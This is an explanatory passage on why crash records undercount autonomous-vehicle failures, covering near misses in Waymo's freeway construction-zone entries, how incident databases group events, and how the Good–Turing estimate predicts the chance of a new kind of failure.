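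Crash records also omit near misses. Waymo's injury rates include none of the 24 times in 2026 that its cars entered freeway construction zones or closed lanes. The public knows the total because the company had to describe these incidents in its recall filings. Near misses are far more common than injuries, so counting them would reveal a dangerous change sooner. But since June 2025, US rules no longer require companies to report many crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage and no injuries.

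The number of incidents depends on how a source groups them. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported failures, counts the 13 times cars entered construction zones in April and May as a single incident. This grouping is useful for studying causes, but not for estimating how often cars enter construction zones. Most of the evidence also comes from the company being examined, and the Cruise case shows that a company may leave out the most damaging part.

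Engineers can use records of past failures to estimate how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War, divides the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once by the total number of failures. If a fleet has had 200 failures, and 20 kinds have each occurred once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 20/200, or 10%.

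The estimate does not indicate how serious the new failure will be. It also assumes that the cars keep driving in the same conditions. Waymo could not have used a log of city driving, however long, to predict the failures that followed when its cars moved onto freeways, because such a log contains no closed freeway lanes.
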